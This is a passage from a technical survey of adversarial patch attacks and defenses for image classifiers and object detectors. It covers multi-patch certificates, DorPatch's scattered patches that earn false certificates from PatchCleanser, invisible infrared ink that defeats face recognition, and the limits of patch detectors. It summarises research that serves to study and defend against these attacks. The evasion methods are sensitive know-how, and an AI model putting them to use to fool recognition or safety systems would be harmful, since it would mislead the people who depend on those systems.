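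More refined certificates lose some of their advantage when the attacker can use several patches. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang and colleagues give an example with eleven local predictions in a row, of which only the third, sixth and ninth are wrong. The attacker can corrupt three predictions. The correct label leads by eight votes to three, which is too little for the simple rule because three corrupted predictions could shift the lead by six. But a single patch can only corrupt three neighboring predictions, one of which is always wrong already. The attacker can therefore flip only two correct votes, and the correct label still wins by six to five. With three tiny patches that can each corrupt one prediction anywhere, the attacker can flip three correct votes and win by six to five.

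### Ignoring single locations

PatchGuard has another option for several patches. Like BagCert, it uses a network in which each output location depends on a small window of pixels and provides evidence for every class. An attacker who controls only a few locations has to make the evidence there very large to change the result. For each class, PatchGuard therefore finds the block of locations with the most evidence and ignores that block if it looks suspicious. The block is as large as the area one patch can affect. With 17-pixel windows spaced 8 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch affects up to 6 × 6 = 36 locations.

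For several patches, Xiang and colleagues propose ignoring the $\alpha$ individual locations with the most evidence, wherever they are. The defender then needs to know only how many locations the patches can affect in total, not how many patches there are. The proof gives the same upper bound on the evidence that can remain for a wrong class as it does when the defense ignores a block.

However, the true class loses more evidence. If a dog's head and tail both provide strong evidence, a 6×6 block may remove only one, while the new rule can remove the strongest locations in both. Xiang and colleagues expect this to lower certified accuracy but give no figures.

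The total number of affected locations also depends on how the attacker divides the area. One 22-pixel patch (1% of the image) affects up to 25 locations, so two can affect 50, compared with 36 for one 32-pixel patch (2%). A defender who sets $\alpha$ for a single 2% patch therefore hasn't accounted for two 1% patches.

### One window for two patches

Li and colleagues found a way to cover two distant patches with relatively few masks. Like Minority Reports, their two-patch defense only detects attacks, by comparing predictions on partly hidden copies of the image. It uses a vision transformer that splits the image into a 14×14 grid of tiles, and each mask hides whole tiles. To certify a clean image, the defense must give all its masked copies the same label, and for every possible placement of the two patches, at least one mask must hide both.

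To hide two patches that are far apart, Li and colleagues let the masks wrap around the image. A window that runs off the right edge continues on the left, and one that runs off the bottom continues at the top. Two patches are then never more than half the image apart along either axis, because the window can wrap in whichever direction is shorter. If each patch touches at most $t$ tiles per axis, a square window with sides of $t + 7$ tiles can therefore cover both.

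A 32-pixel patch can touch three tiles per axis, so the window is 10×10 tiles. It has 196 starting positions, so the defense needs only 196 predictions, but each window hides 100 of the 196 tiles, or 51% of the image. Separate 3×3 masks for the two patches would hide at most 9% of the image, but there would be more than 10,000 pairs of masks.

The window has to be this large mostly because the patches can be far apart. A 1% patch, 22 pixels wide, can touch three tiles per axis, just as a 2% patch can, so two 1% patches require the same window as two 2% patches. Even two altered pixels would require a window of 8×8 tiles, which would hide a third of the image.

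Li and colleagues write that in real attacks "we cannot restrict how many patches an attacker can use", but they develop the method only for two. The same reasoning gives the window size for more patches. Along each axis, the largest gap between neighboring starting points of $K$ patches is at least $14/K$ tiles, and the window can skip that gap.

| 32-pixel patches | Window (tiles) | Share of the image hidden |
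|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3×3 | 5% |
| 2 | 10×10 | 51% |
| 3 | 12×12 | 73% |
| 4 | 13×13 | 86% |
| 5 | 14×14 | 100% |

The windows are also unsuitable for recovering the label with PatchCleanser's algorithm, because two of the 10×10 windows can together hide 84% of the image. *PatchCensor* (2021), another certified defense for vision transformers, leaves multiple patches to future work because the number of masked versions might become too large.

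### Images with several labels

For images with several labels, *PatchDEMUX* treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question and applies an existing certified defense to each. If that defense can handle several patches, so can PatchDEMUX's basic certificate. If the defense is PatchCleanser, PatchDEMUX would need the same four-mask combinations and the computation they require. All the experiments in *PatchDEMUX* use one patch.

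Its tighter certificate assumes there is only one patch. Suppose an image contains a dog, a bicycle and people, and none of the three labels can be certified on its own. The dog and the bicycle are vulnerable to a patch in the bottom left corner, and the people to one near the top. A single patch can't be in both places, so at least one of the three labels must survive any attack. With a 2% patch on the MS-COCO benchmark, this reasoning raises certified average precision from 41.8 to 44.9.

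An attacker with two patches could put one in each place and remove all three labels. A defender could repeat the calculation for pairs of locations, but this would roughly square the number of cases to check.

### Scattered pixels

An attacker who keeps dividing the same area into smaller patches ends up with single pixels, and the only remaining limit is on the number of altered pixels (the $L_0$ norm of the change). *PatchGuard* (Xiang et al.) notes that attacks with widely separated patches come close to this case. A certificate for 1,000 altered pixels would cover a 31×31 sticker, ten 10×10 stickers or 1,000 scattered pixels, so the defender wouldn't have to assume anything about the shape or number of patches.

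Levine and Feizi found that such a certificate cannot use the fact that a patch's pixels are adjacent. Suppose 25 pixels are altered on a 32×32 image and the defense votes on 5×5 blocks. If the pixels form a square, they touch 81 of the 1,024 blocks, and the winning label needs a lead of 16% of the votes. If every two pixels are at least five pixels apart along at least one axis, each touches 25 blocks that no other altered pixel touches. Together they control 61% of the votes, so no certificate is possible.

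A defense can avoid this by voting on random sets of 25 pixels instead of blocks. Any 25 altered pixels then affect about 46% of the sets, however they are arranged, so the winning label needs a lead of about 93%. That is possible in theory, but the classifier would have to label almost every image correctly from nearly any 25 scattered pixels. For a square patch, this defense requires almost six times the lead that block voting does.

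Chiang and colleagues, whose defense doesn't use votes, found the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, they certified fewer images against any ten altered pixels than against a 25-pixel square.

### Four patches of invisible ink

Attackers can also optimize several patches together. In *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025) attack systems that recognize faces in near-infrared light, which cameras can use in the dark. They paint four patches on a person's face with a transparent ink that absorbs infrared, so the patches look dark to the camera while people see nothing unusual.

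The attacker controls only the outlines and positions of the patches, as in the infrared clothing attack. Each outline is a smooth curve through eight points around a center, each between 2 and 20 pixels from that center. The patches can go on areas such as the forehead and cheeks, but not over the eyes or mouth.

The attack starts with 40 random arrangements of four patches. In each round, it mixes and mutates them and keeps any new arrangement that works better than the old one. It runs for up to 200 rounds and needs only the identity scores the system returns. It also simulates how skin reflects infrared light so that the digital patches resemble real ink.

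Xie and colleagues tested digital patches on four recognition models and three sets of faces. Averaged over their listed results, the attack made the system miss the right person in 79% of cases and mistake the person for a chosen target in 52%. (They give the first figure as 65% in their text, which is apparently the average of the two.) An earlier attack with printed eyeglass frames, optimized on one model and tested on another, averaged 38% and 19% respectively. However, Xie and colleagues' attack could query the target model about 8,000 times per face, while the eyeglass attack got no feedback from it.

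The physical test used 35-second videos of faces turning in different directions. The table shows the share of frames in which the system failed to recognize the person.

| Model | Optimized ink | Printed glasses | Random ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeSt | 95.4% | 100% | 90.9% |
| LightCNN | 83.5% | 55.4% | 28.9% |
| LightCNN-DVG | 80.1% | 22.5% | 13.9% |
| LightCNN-Rob | 70.8% | 78.7% | 50.3% |

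The ink has the highest average, at 82%, but the glasses did better on two of the four models. Against ResNeSt, ink in random places was almost as effective as the optimized patches, so that result is weak evidence that the optimization helped. When Xie and colleagues set the pixels under the ink to black during optimization instead of simulating reflected light, the average fell to 45%.

Xie and colleagues also used digital patches to test how much the outlines and positions contribute separately. Attacks succeeded in 83% of cases on average when they optimized both together. The success rate was 17% when they optimized only the outlines and placed the patches randomly, and 20% when they kept the optimized positions but replaced the outlines with simple shapes such as circles and squares. The 20% probably understates the value of position, because the search had chosen those positions for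 different outlines. They used four patches throughout, so their results don't show how success depends on the number of patches.

Four patches spread over a face would be difficult for a certified defense to handle. One square around all four would cover much of the face. With a set of 36 masks, PatchCleanser would start with 58,905 combinations of four, and certifying an image would require correct predictions under more than 30 million combinations of eight.

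## Scattered patches that earn a false certificate

The infrared ink attack used four patches. *DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) removed the limit on the number of patches. Its attack can change pixels anywhere in an image, up to a total of 3%, 6% or 12% of them. The changed pixels come in blocks of at least 7×7, so that an attacker can print them and cut them out. On a 224×224 image, 3% is enough for about 30 blocks of that size and 12% for about 120, although neighboring blocks can join into larger pieces.

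None of PatchCleanser's masks can cover a patch whose pieces are scattered across the image, so its proof doesn't apply to this attack. He et al. found that the attack also nearly always defeated PatchCleanser in practice, and that many of the wrong labels passed the same test that PatchCleanser uses to certify clean images.

### Why spreading is not enough

Scattered stickers predate PatchCleanser. Eykholt and colleagues designed their stop-sign stickers with RP2, which finds the most vulnerable parts of an image and then optimizes the stickers' content for those places. No single mask can hide all the stickers, so RP2 might get past PatchCleanser easily.

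RP2's stickers often don't earn a false certificate, because RP2 optimizes them to work together on the whole image. If a mask hides several of them, the rest may be too weak to fool the classifier, which then returns the true label. That label often survives the second round too, since the added masks hide either more stickers or a bit more of the object. PatchCleanser then returns the true label, though no theorem guarantees this.

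To beat the defense reliably, the attacker needs a wrong label that stays the same under masking. DorPatch blanks out random squares of the image while it optimizes the patch, so the patch has to work with parts of it missing. It also favors spreading the patch's pixels evenly over the image. If the attacker doesn't care which wrong label appears, DorPatch fixes on one partway through, because different wrong labels under different masks would count as a disagreement.

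A clean photograph of a dog has the same kind of redundancy. The ears, fur and legs each give the classifier some evidence, so the predicted label stays the same under two masks. PatchCleanser's certificate depends on this redundancy, which a scattered patch can also give to a wrong label. Larger masks would hide more of the patch but also more of the dog.

In He and colleagues' threat model, the attacker knows the classifier and all its parameters but nothing about any defense. The squares in the optimization are random, not copied from PatchCleanser's masks. Still, the attack is clearly designed against masking defenses, so "no knowledge of the defense" understates what the attacker knows.

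### Evasion and certified errors

The digital tests used 1,000 ImageNet images that the undefended ResNet classified correctly. The table shows the results with PatchCleanser set up for one square patch covering 3% of the image. LaVAN refers to a single compact patch at a random location. The last column gives the share of patched images that received a wrong label and passed the certification test.

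| Pixels changed | Attack | Accuracy, no defense | Accuracy, PatchCleanser | Wrong and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | LaVAN | 6.2% | 89.1% | 0% |
| 3% | RP2 | 0% | 56.4% | 0.8% |
| 3% | DorPatch | 4.4% | 10.2% | 49.8% |
| 6% | LaVAN | 1.2% | 82.8% | 0% |
| 6% | RP2 | 0% | 25.8% | 2.7% |
| 6% | DorPatch | 0.8% | 1.2% | 80.9% |
| 12% | LaVAN | 0% | 76.2% | 0% |
| 12% | RP2 | 0% | 16.7% | 5.5% |
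| 12% | DorPatch | 0.8% | 1.0% | 87.1% |

RP2 left PatchCleanser with only 17% accuracy at the largest budget, but it very rarely produced a wrong label that passed the certification test. He et al.'s claim that RP2 cannot evade PatchCleanser is therefore too strong.

Setting up PatchCleanser for a larger patch hardly helped against DorPatch. When it was set up for a 12% square, its accuracy was 11.2% against the 3% attack and 1.0% against the 12% attack. The share of certified errors fell somewhat, to 38.1% and 75.8% respectively.

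Clean images pass the same test less often. When Xiang and colleagues assumed a patch covering 8% of the image, only 46% of clean ImageNet images passed, even though they used a stronger network than the ResNet in the DorPatch tests.

Removing parts of the attack shows that tolerance to masking matters far more than an even spread of pixels. Without the random blanking, the 3% attack still fooled the undefended classifier on 95% of images, but PatchCleanser's accuracy rose from about 10% to between 87% and 90%, and no wrong label passed the test. Without the term that spreads the pixels evenly, PatchCleanser's accuracy stayed between 9% and 11%, and the share of certified errors fell by 2 to 11 percentage points.

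Getting a false certificate is harder than evading the defense, because the model must predict the same wrong label under every pair of masks. At a 12% budget, an attack using a different optimization method lowered PatchCleanser's accuracy to 2.5%, nearly as far as the standard version did, but it produced certified errors for only 16% to 58% of images, depending on the patch size the defense was designed for.

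The attacker can also choose which wrong label the classifier gives. With a 3% budget and random target labels, the classifier gave the target label for 91% of images, with or without PatchCleanser, and between 22% and 47% of patched images passed the test. He and colleagues allowed these attacks to change the pixels much more strongly, and the average distortion was almost four times that of the attacks without a target.

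Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were similar. DorPatch also did well against the two early empirical defenses, although it made no adjustment for them. With a 3% budget, it left accuracy at 36% with local gradients smoothing and 20% with digital watermarking, while two attacks that used a compact patch left it above 98%.

### Two signs on a wall

For the physical test, He and colleagues chose two street-sign photographs from ImageNet that PatchCleanser could certify. They printed each photograph, stuck it on a wall and attached the pieces of a patch that covered 12% of the photograph. The pieces looked like greenish stains near the edges of the sign. They then filmed the prints with a phone from 0.4 and 0.7 meters away, at angles of up to 30 degrees and in different lighting, and took 1,000 frames for each test.

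| Attack | No defense | Planned for 3% | Planned for 6% | Planned for 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One inconspicuous patch | 16.0% | 91.4% | 90.4% | 66.4% |
| DorPatch | 0% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 2.1% |

PatchCleanser had valid certificates for both original photographs against any single square up to the planned size, but it still misclassified about 98% of the frames with the scattered patch. The table gives accuracy, and He et al. don't report how many of the wrong labels would have passed the certification test.

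The experiment used only two flat prints, so it can't show how often the attack would work on real objects. If a sign 75 centimeters wide filled the classifier's image, a 7-pixel piece would be about 2.3 centimeters wide. A camera farther away would blur such a piece or miss it. Preparing a scattered patch took about 30 minutes, most of it spent cutting, compared with 5 minutes for the single patch. By lining up the pieces on a printed template, He and colleagues could stick them on in one or two minutes.

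### Reading the proof backward

The false certificates are consistent with PatchCleanser's theorem, which Xiang and colleagues apply only to labeled test images. Given the true label, their certification procedure would reject a DorPatch image.

He and colleagues instead treat an input as certified if all the masked predictions agree with one another. This turns the test into a run-time certificate, a claim of robustness for an input seen in use, whose true label and history are unknown. In Zhou and colleagues' version, the classifier's own prediction takes the place of the true label. An input $\hat{x}$ passes if

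$$F(\hat{x} \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = F(\hat{x}) \quad \text{for all } m_0, m_1 \in \mathcal{M}$$

PatchCleanser's theorem guarantees that adding one more allowed patch to this input can't change the answer, even if the input is a DorPatch image. In that case the certificate is right about the answer being stable, but the answer is wrong.

A run-time certificate can still be useful if the attacker obeys the patch budget. Suppose $\hat{x}$ is a clean image $x$ with a patch in an allowed region. Restoring that region turns $\hat{x}$ back into $x$, so an allowed patch can produce $x$ from $\hat{x}$. If no allowed patch can change the defended model's label for $\hat{x}$, the model must give $\hat{x}$ and $x$ the same label.

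Zhou and colleagues credit this kind of certificate to *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022), which presents a defense for models that label every pixel of an image. The defense makes several copies of the image, each showing only some strips, fills the gaps with an image-completion model, and takes a vote for each pixel. In one version there are five copies, and a patch can affect at most two. If all five votes for a pixel agree, at least three come from copies that show none of the patch. Those three would also be a majority on the clean image, so the patch hasn't changed the label. With this kind of defense, Yatsura and colleagues certified 46% of pixels on the ADE20K benchmark against a patch covering 0.5% of the image.

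A patch with a piece in every strip can affect all five votes, so a unanimous vote proves nothing about the clean image. PatchCleanser's argument fails at an earlier step because no allowed region contains all of DorPatch's pixels, so restoring one region doesn't bring back the clean image.

Defenses against faint whole-image changes have the same problem. *Breaking certified defenses (2020)* describes an attack that obtains "spoofed" certificates by making smooth, natural-looking changes that are too large for the certified range. In *Et Tu Certifications (2023)*, an attack that used the certificates as a guide found the smallest adversarial changes 74% more often than comparable attacks. The position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security (2025)* concludes more generally that a certificate can't distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones, since both can have one.

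### False certificates within the budget

An attacker who stays within the budget has far fewer opportunities to earn a false certificate. If PatchCleanser can certify the clean image, no harmful patched version of it can pass the run-time test. Zhou and colleagues prove this by considering the mask that hides the patch. The classifier returns the true label with that mask and a wrong label without one, so the patched image fails the test.

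The same proof limits how useful the test is during an attack. PatchCleanser may well recover the right label for a patched image, but it can't issue a run-time certificate for that image. PatchCURE uses the same condition and has the same problem. When Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with 32-pixel patches, PatchCURE returned the right label for 62% of them and certified none.

If PatchCleanser can't certify the clean image, a patched version may still pass certification with a wrong label. Suppose one mask hides the digits on a 50 km/h sign, and the classifier then answers "100" whatever second mask is added. An attacker can place a patch in the area that mask covers and design it so that all the other mask pairs also give "100". The patched sign is then certified as a speed limit of 100.

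However, this works only if PatchCleanser already misreads the clean sign. The mask over the digits gives "100" under every second mask, so the algorithm trusts that minority prediction. More generally, the argument about restoring the region shows that, within the budget, a certified wrong label must be the label the defended model gives the clean image. PatchCleanser's clean accuracy on ImageNet is about 84%, so this could happen for at most about 16% of images, and the attacker would still have to find a patch that works. DorPatch doesn't need the defended model to misclassify the clean image, which is why it could get certificates for so many wrong labels.

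Defenses that raise an alarm when any single masked prediction disagrees are easier to fool in this way. The clean image has to give the attacker's chosen wrong label only under the one or few masks that hide the patch. In their 2025 work on certified detection, Zhou and colleagues tested this with 32-pixel patches. The attack avoided the alarm for almost all the ImageNet images that the simple form of this defense couldn't certify, and for more than a quarter of the uncertified traffic signs. With PatchCleanser's mask pairs, a series of predictions that the attacker can't influence must all agree on the wrong label, so the attack should succeed much less often.

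### Up to four masks

MRCert, which Zhou and colleagues published in October 2026, is an attempt to make run-time certificates work for a masking defense. The input may already contain a patch, and MRCert has to show that one more wouldn't change the defense's answer, so some of the images it has to cover differ from the clean original by two patches.

PatchCleanser's two-patch extension doesn't solve this. It treats every input as if it might contain two patches, so to certify an input that already contains some, it would have to prepare for still more. MRCert instead uses different tests for different kinds of input:

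1. Apply every pair of masks. If all the predictions match the prediction without masks, treat the input as clean and return that label.
2. Otherwise, look for one mask whose prediction stays the same under any two additional masks. If there is one, treat the input as having one patch, hidden by that mask, and return its label.
3. Otherwise, look for a pair of masks whose prediction stays the same under any two additional masks. If there is one, treat the input as having two patches and return the pair's label.
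4. If none of these tests succeeds, return the prediction without masks.

Each certificate requires one more mask than the test that chose the label. MRCert certifies an apparently clean input if its label stays the same under every combination of three masks. For an input that seems to have one patch, the label under the first mask must stay the same when any three more are added, for a total of four. MRCert doesn't certify inputs that seem to have two patches.

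If a clean image keeps its label under every combination of four masks, MRCert is guaranteed to certify that label for the image and for every version of it with one allowed patch. Zhou and colleagues call this round-trip certification. PatchCleanser needs the same four-mask condition to certify an image against two patches.

The table shows Zhou and colleagues' results on 500 ImageNet images after an actual patch attack. The last column, which they call adversarial certified accuracy, covers only the images on which the patch fooled the undefended classifier. It gives the share of those images for which the defense returned the right label with a certificate.

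| Patch (pixels) | Defense | Correct | Correct and certified | Adversarial certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | PatchCURE | 67.6% | 12.8% | 0% |
| 16×16 | MRCert | 62.4% | 44.2% | 35.1% |
| 32×32 | PatchCURE | 62.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 32×32 | MRCert | 49.0% | 24.8% | 24.8% |

The 35.1% is an advance over zero, but a 16-pixel patch covers only 0.5% of the image, a quarter of the usual 2%. MRCert returns the right label less often than PatchCURE, by 13 percentage points for the larger patch. The extra masks needed for a certificate make the object harder to recognize. On the ten easy classes of Imagenette, adversarial certified accuracy was higher, at 88.1% for 16-pixel patches and 80.2% for 32-pixel ones.

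The guarantee computed from clean ImageNet images covers 38.7% of them for 16-pixel patches and 15.6% for 32-pixel patches. Voting defenses can also issue certificates at run time, because a label that wins by a large enough margin must also have won before the patch was added. The voting defense in Zhou and colleagues' comparison reached 30.5% and 12.1% for the same patch sizes. Its clean accuracy was 71.4%, 10 points below MRCert's, and this lower accuracy also leaves more images for which an attacker within the budget could get a wrong label certified.

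Certifying the whole ImageNet validation set with MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. That may be acceptable at a checkpoint but is too slow for a moving car.

All these guarantees assume that every input is a clean image with at most one square patch of limited size added. Zhou and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. They need it because the certificate compares the input with a clean original that differs from it only inside an allowed region.

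A DorPatch image violates the premise, and MRCert would probably treat many such images as clean. MRCert first checks whether the predictions under all mask pairs agree, and half or more of the DorPatch images passed that check when PatchCleanser was set for a 3% patch. To get a certificate, the wrong label would also have to survive a third mask. DorPatch's patches are designed to withstand two, so some of them might fail, but an attacker could optimize for three. Nobody seems to have tested this.

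Zhou and colleagues sketch an extension to $N$ patches in which a clean image must keep its label under every combination of $2N$ masks. Thirty separate pieces would require 60 masks at a time. With PatchCleanser's usual set of 36 masks, some combinations would hide the entire image.

### Does the attack defeat every bounded defense?

He et al. argue that all certified defenses that rely on bounded patches are "practically evadable" by attacks like theirs. None of the proofs covers such attacks, but an attack that a proof doesn't cover can still fail, and PatchCleanser was the only certified defense they tested.

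The argument is strongest for other masking defenses. Any defense that accepts a label because it stays the same under masks small enough to leave the object recognizable should have trouble with a patch whose effect survives those masks. This includes certified detection. If a DorPatch image passed PatchCleanser's test, the classifier gave the same wrong label under each mask on its own, so a detector that compares those predictions would presumably raise no alarm.

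Against a voting defense with 19-pixel column bands, nine well-spaced pieces, each 7 pixels wide, are enough to touch all 224 bands, so the defense cannot certify any image against such a patch. But the attacker would still have to change the labels of many narrow bands, each containing only a few altered blocks. He et al. optimized their patches for mostly visible images, so those patches might do poorly here, though an attack designed for bands might do better.

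Networks with small windows should be even harder to attack this way. Each 7-pixel piece touches just over 1% of the possible 17-pixel windows, so 30 pieces can touch little more than a third of them. A certificate is then possible in principle if the correct label has a very large lead. With 60 well-separated pieces, the attacker could touch well over half of the windows, and no certificate would be possible. It is again unknown whether the attack would then succeed.

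Whether the attack is practical also depends on what the attacker knows. He and colleagues optimized each patch for one image and one known classifier. When they tried 6% patches made for one network on another with no defense, the patches succeeded on 45.3% of images. They suggest that keeping the model secret is the best protection for now. That would lower the risk, but 45% is a high success rate for an attacker who can try several patches.

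The other countermeasures in *DorPatch* are only partly effective. Using two masks at a time in PatchCleanser raised accuracy from about 10% to 16% against the 3% attack, and from 1% to between 3% and 4% against the 6% attack. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, helped more. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on faint whole-image changes classified 57% of images correctly under the 3% attack, compared with less than 1% for the ordinary version, and 13% under the 12% attack. A different network, trained on rectangular patches covering 12% of the image, was correct on 30% of images under the 3% attack and 1% under the 12% attack.

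He and colleagues expect training on DorPatch images themselves to work better, but they didn't try it, and it would take a lot of computation. For signs with words on them, they suggest checking the classifier's output against a text reader's, so that an attacker would have to fool both. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the attack or a defense built specifically against it. Zhou and colleagues don't cite DorPatch in their work on MRCert.

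## Size, shape and number limits built into patch detectors

Many empirical defenses try to find the patch and then cover it, repaint the area or raise an alarm. Empirical defenses don't define a set of regions that a scattered or oversized patch could fall outside, but the designer still has to decide what a patch looks like and build that decision into a window size, a threshold or a set of training images.

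### Filling in a square

In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) defend object detectors with a second network, a segmenter, that labels each pixel as patch or background. They trained it on 55,000 images attacked with 100×100 square patches, and then on new patches optimized to fool the segmenter. A further step, shape completion, corrects the segmenter's mistakes by assuming the patch is square.

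Let $\hat{M}$ be the set of pixels labeled as patch, $Q$ any $s \times s$ square in the image, and $d(\hat{M},Q)$ the number of pixels that belong to one but not the other. The defense covers every square that satisfies

$$\frac{d(\hat{M},Q)}{s^2} \le \gamma$$

If the patch is an $s \times s$ square and the segmenter mislabels at most $\gamma s^2$ pixels, the patch is one of these squares, and the defense covers all of it. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and a 100×100 patch, for example, the segmenter can mislabel up to 2,000 pixels of the image. This conditional guarantee is not a certificate, because the defense doesn't limit how many errors an attacker can cause.

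The defender needs a list of candidate values for $s$ but not the exact value. For the COCO benchmark, the list was 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 pixels. The defense starts with a small $\gamma$ and raises it until some square qualifies. If none does before $\gamma$ reaches a maximum, the defense treats the image as free of patches.

The main tests used only patch sizes on the list. A perfectly segmented 60×60 patch would differ from the best-fitting 75×75 square by 36% of that square's area, and from a 50×50 square by 44%. Shape completion would therefore find nothing until $\gamma$ reached 0.36.

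A second patch causes a bigger problem. Suppose the segmenter perfectly labels two 100×100 patches that are too far apart for any square on the list to touch both. Every candidate square then has a mismatch of at least 100%, because the other patch counts as an error. But $\gamma$ must be below 1, since otherwise every square would match even an empty segmentation. By this rule, shape completion would detect no patch.

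Liu and colleagues' fallback for unknown shapes is to cover the segmenter's raw output along with any completed squares. This would also cover the two patches in the example, but only as accurately as the segmenter labels them.

With this fallback, the defense held up well against attacks that took it into account and used rectangles, circles, diamonds, triangles and ellipses with as many pixels as the squares. With 100×100-pixel square patches, the detector's average precision on COCO was 14.4% without the defense and 44.0% with it, compared with 49.0% on clean images. The square assumption therefore does little harm as long as the segmenter recognizes the content.

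### One patch divided into two or four

Isolating the effect of patch number requires varying the number while keeping the total area constant. Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) tested several detectors this way in *Saliuitl*. In their ImageNet tests, a single patch was a 32×32 square, two patches each had half that area, and four each had a quarter. They optimized the patches for each image and placed them as mirror images of each other.

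Dividing the patch area among more patches made the attack stronger. According to the supplement to *Saliuitl*, the undefended classifier failed on 89.6% of images with one patch, 94.3% with two and 98.5% with four. On CIFAR-10, the failure rates were 50.2%, 68.8% and 79.2%.

For object detection, Byrd Victorica and colleagues used an existing patch that hides objects, without optimizing it again. They used either one patch covering 20% of the object's bounding box or two identical copies covering 10% each. To make a triangle of the same area, they doubled the area of a square patch and cut it along the diagonal.

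The table gives recovery rates, the share of successfully attacked images for which the defense restored the model's original output.

| Defense | ImageNet, 1 patch | ImageNet, 2 | ImageNet, 4 | VOC, 1 patch | VOC, 2 | VOC, triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | 92.9% | 17.9% | 9.5% | 15.9% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Jedi | 81.0% | 67.5% | 60.3% | 24.2% | 20.1% | 16.1% |
| PAD | 88.4% | 86.2% | 82.2% | 29.4% | 24.3% | 15.0% |
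| NutNet | 90.9% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 16.4% | 10.3% | 1.7% |
| Saliuitl | 88.7% | 85.4% | 84.4% | 54.0% | 53.8% | 42.4% |

All of these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Byrd Victorica and colleagues report, for each attack, the setting that best balances images recovered against clean predictions lost. A defender would have to choose one setting without knowing which attack to expect.

### A fixed window

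Themis, which Han, Hu and colleagues published in 2023, looks for dense activity in the output of the network's first convolutional layer. By default, it keeps only neurons whose activation is at least 75% of the maximum. It then slides a square window over them and marks any position where at least 85% of the neurons remain as a candidate patch. Themis covers the candidate and checks whether the model's output changes.

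The method sets the window's size from an assumed upper bound on patch size and assumes at most one patch per image. If the window fits a 32×32 patch, a patch with half the area fills only half of the window and one with a quarter of the area fills only a quarter, so neither reaches the default threshold. A right triangle with the same area as the square can fill at most 83% of the window, leaving at least 17% of the triangle outside.

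Byrd Victorica and colleagues varied both thresholds from 5% to 95%, and the best setting recovered only 17.9% of ImageNet images with two patches, so the window is probably not the only problem. If the defense covers one candidate at a time, the other patch remains active.

They also tested Themis with a window sized for patches half the true size. Recovery from a single patch on ImageNet fell by 6 percentage points, from 92.9% to 86.6%, whereas adding a second patch had lowered it by 75 points. On VOC, the smaller window raised recovery from 15.9% to 21.6%. Patches there vary with the size of the object, and the original window fitted the largest, so it was presumably too big for most.

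### Compact areas of high entropy

Jedi, by Tarchoun and colleagues, slides a window over the image's pixels and computes the entropy, which is high where pixel values vary widely and unpredictably. It flags areas whose entropy exceeds a threshold based partly on the current image and partly on statistics from clean images. Jedi then removes scattered spots, uses an autoencoder to turn the remaining areas into complete patch outlines, and repaints the pixels inside. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), Jedi's developers reported detecting 90% of patches on average and recovering from up to 94% of successful attacks.

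Jedi sets no explicit maximum number of patches, but its filter for scattered spots favors compact patches. The filter might discard small, separate pieces like those in DorPatch, though this seems to be untested. The autoencoder also learned patch outlines from particular attacks. Byrd Victorica and colleagues note that the official code includes two versions, chosen according to the type of patch attack rather than the images.

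Jedi's recovery rate on ImageNet fell gradually, from 81.0% with one patch to 60.3% with four. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 81.1% to 25.4%. The total patch area stayed the same, so Jedi is weaker against smaller and more numerous patches, though the tests don't show whether size or number matters more.

### Heat maps and a segmentation model

PAD, which Jing and colleagues published in 2024, also compares windows within an image. One heat map shows how little each area relates to its surroundings, and another shows how irregular its content is. PAD combines the two maps, applies a threshold based on the image's own statistics, and uses the general-purpose segmentation model SAM to find the exact outline of each suspicious area, which it then blackens.

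The number of patches has little effect on PAD on ImageNet, where it still recovered 82.2% of images with four patches. But PAD lost about 20% of the correct predictions on clean images, compared with less than 1% for Themis. PAD is limited mainly by contrast, since a patch has to stand out from the rest of the image to be detected, and many harmless objects also stand out.

NutNet reconstructs the image with an autoencoder trained on clean images, then covers the blocks that it reconstructs badly. Its recovery rate on ImageNet is almost the same for one, two and four patches, but it loses 7% to 9% of predictions on clean images.

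Triangular patches reduced recovery for every defense in the table. On VOC, they fooled the undefended detector about as often as the two square patches did, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Byrd Victorica and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks' square filters caused the drop in recovery, at least for Saliuitl.

The triangle results on ImageNet, which the table leaves out, are harder to interpret. All five defenses had recovery rates between 42% and 52%, but the triangles were not optimized for their new outline and fooled the classifier on only 8.9% of images. These images were probably unusually easy to misclassify, because the defenses also did worse on them when no triangle was present. PAD lost 46% of clean predictions on these images, compared with 21% on the images in the single-patch test, and Saliuitl lost 6%, compared with 0.7%.

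### Many thresholds instead of one

Byrd Victorica and colleagues designed SpaNN to raise an alarm regardless of the number of patches. It works as follows:

1. Take the activations of an early layer of the defended network.
2. For each of 20 thresholds, from 0% to 95% of the maximum activation, keep the neurons at or above it.
3. Group neighboring neurons into clusters, each with at least four neurons.
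4. For every threshold, record the number of remaining neurons, the number of clusters, the average distance between neurons in a cluster, and how much that distance varies between clusters.
5. Feed the resulting four curves to a small network that outputs a detection score.

SpaNN rescales every curve to the range from −1 to 1 before the last step. The small network therefore receives the shape of each curve but not the actual number of clusters, which probably explains why the number of patches makes so little difference. Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained this network only on clean images and images with single-patch attacks.

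The next table gives detection accuracy, the share of images that a method correctly labels as clean or attacked. It covers only attacks that fooled the undefended model. Half the images are clean, so a method that labeled every image clean would score 50%. NAPGuard is an object detector trained to find patches.

| Method | ImageNet, 1 patch | ImageNet, 2 | ImageNet, 4 | VOC, 1 patch | VOC, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
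| SpaNN | 96.7% | 96.6% | 97.3% | 86.1% | 91.2% |
| Themis | 97.7% | 63.9% | 57.8% | 80.5% | 83.5% |
| Jedi | 89.1% | 83.0% | 80.0% | 65.2% | 62.3% |
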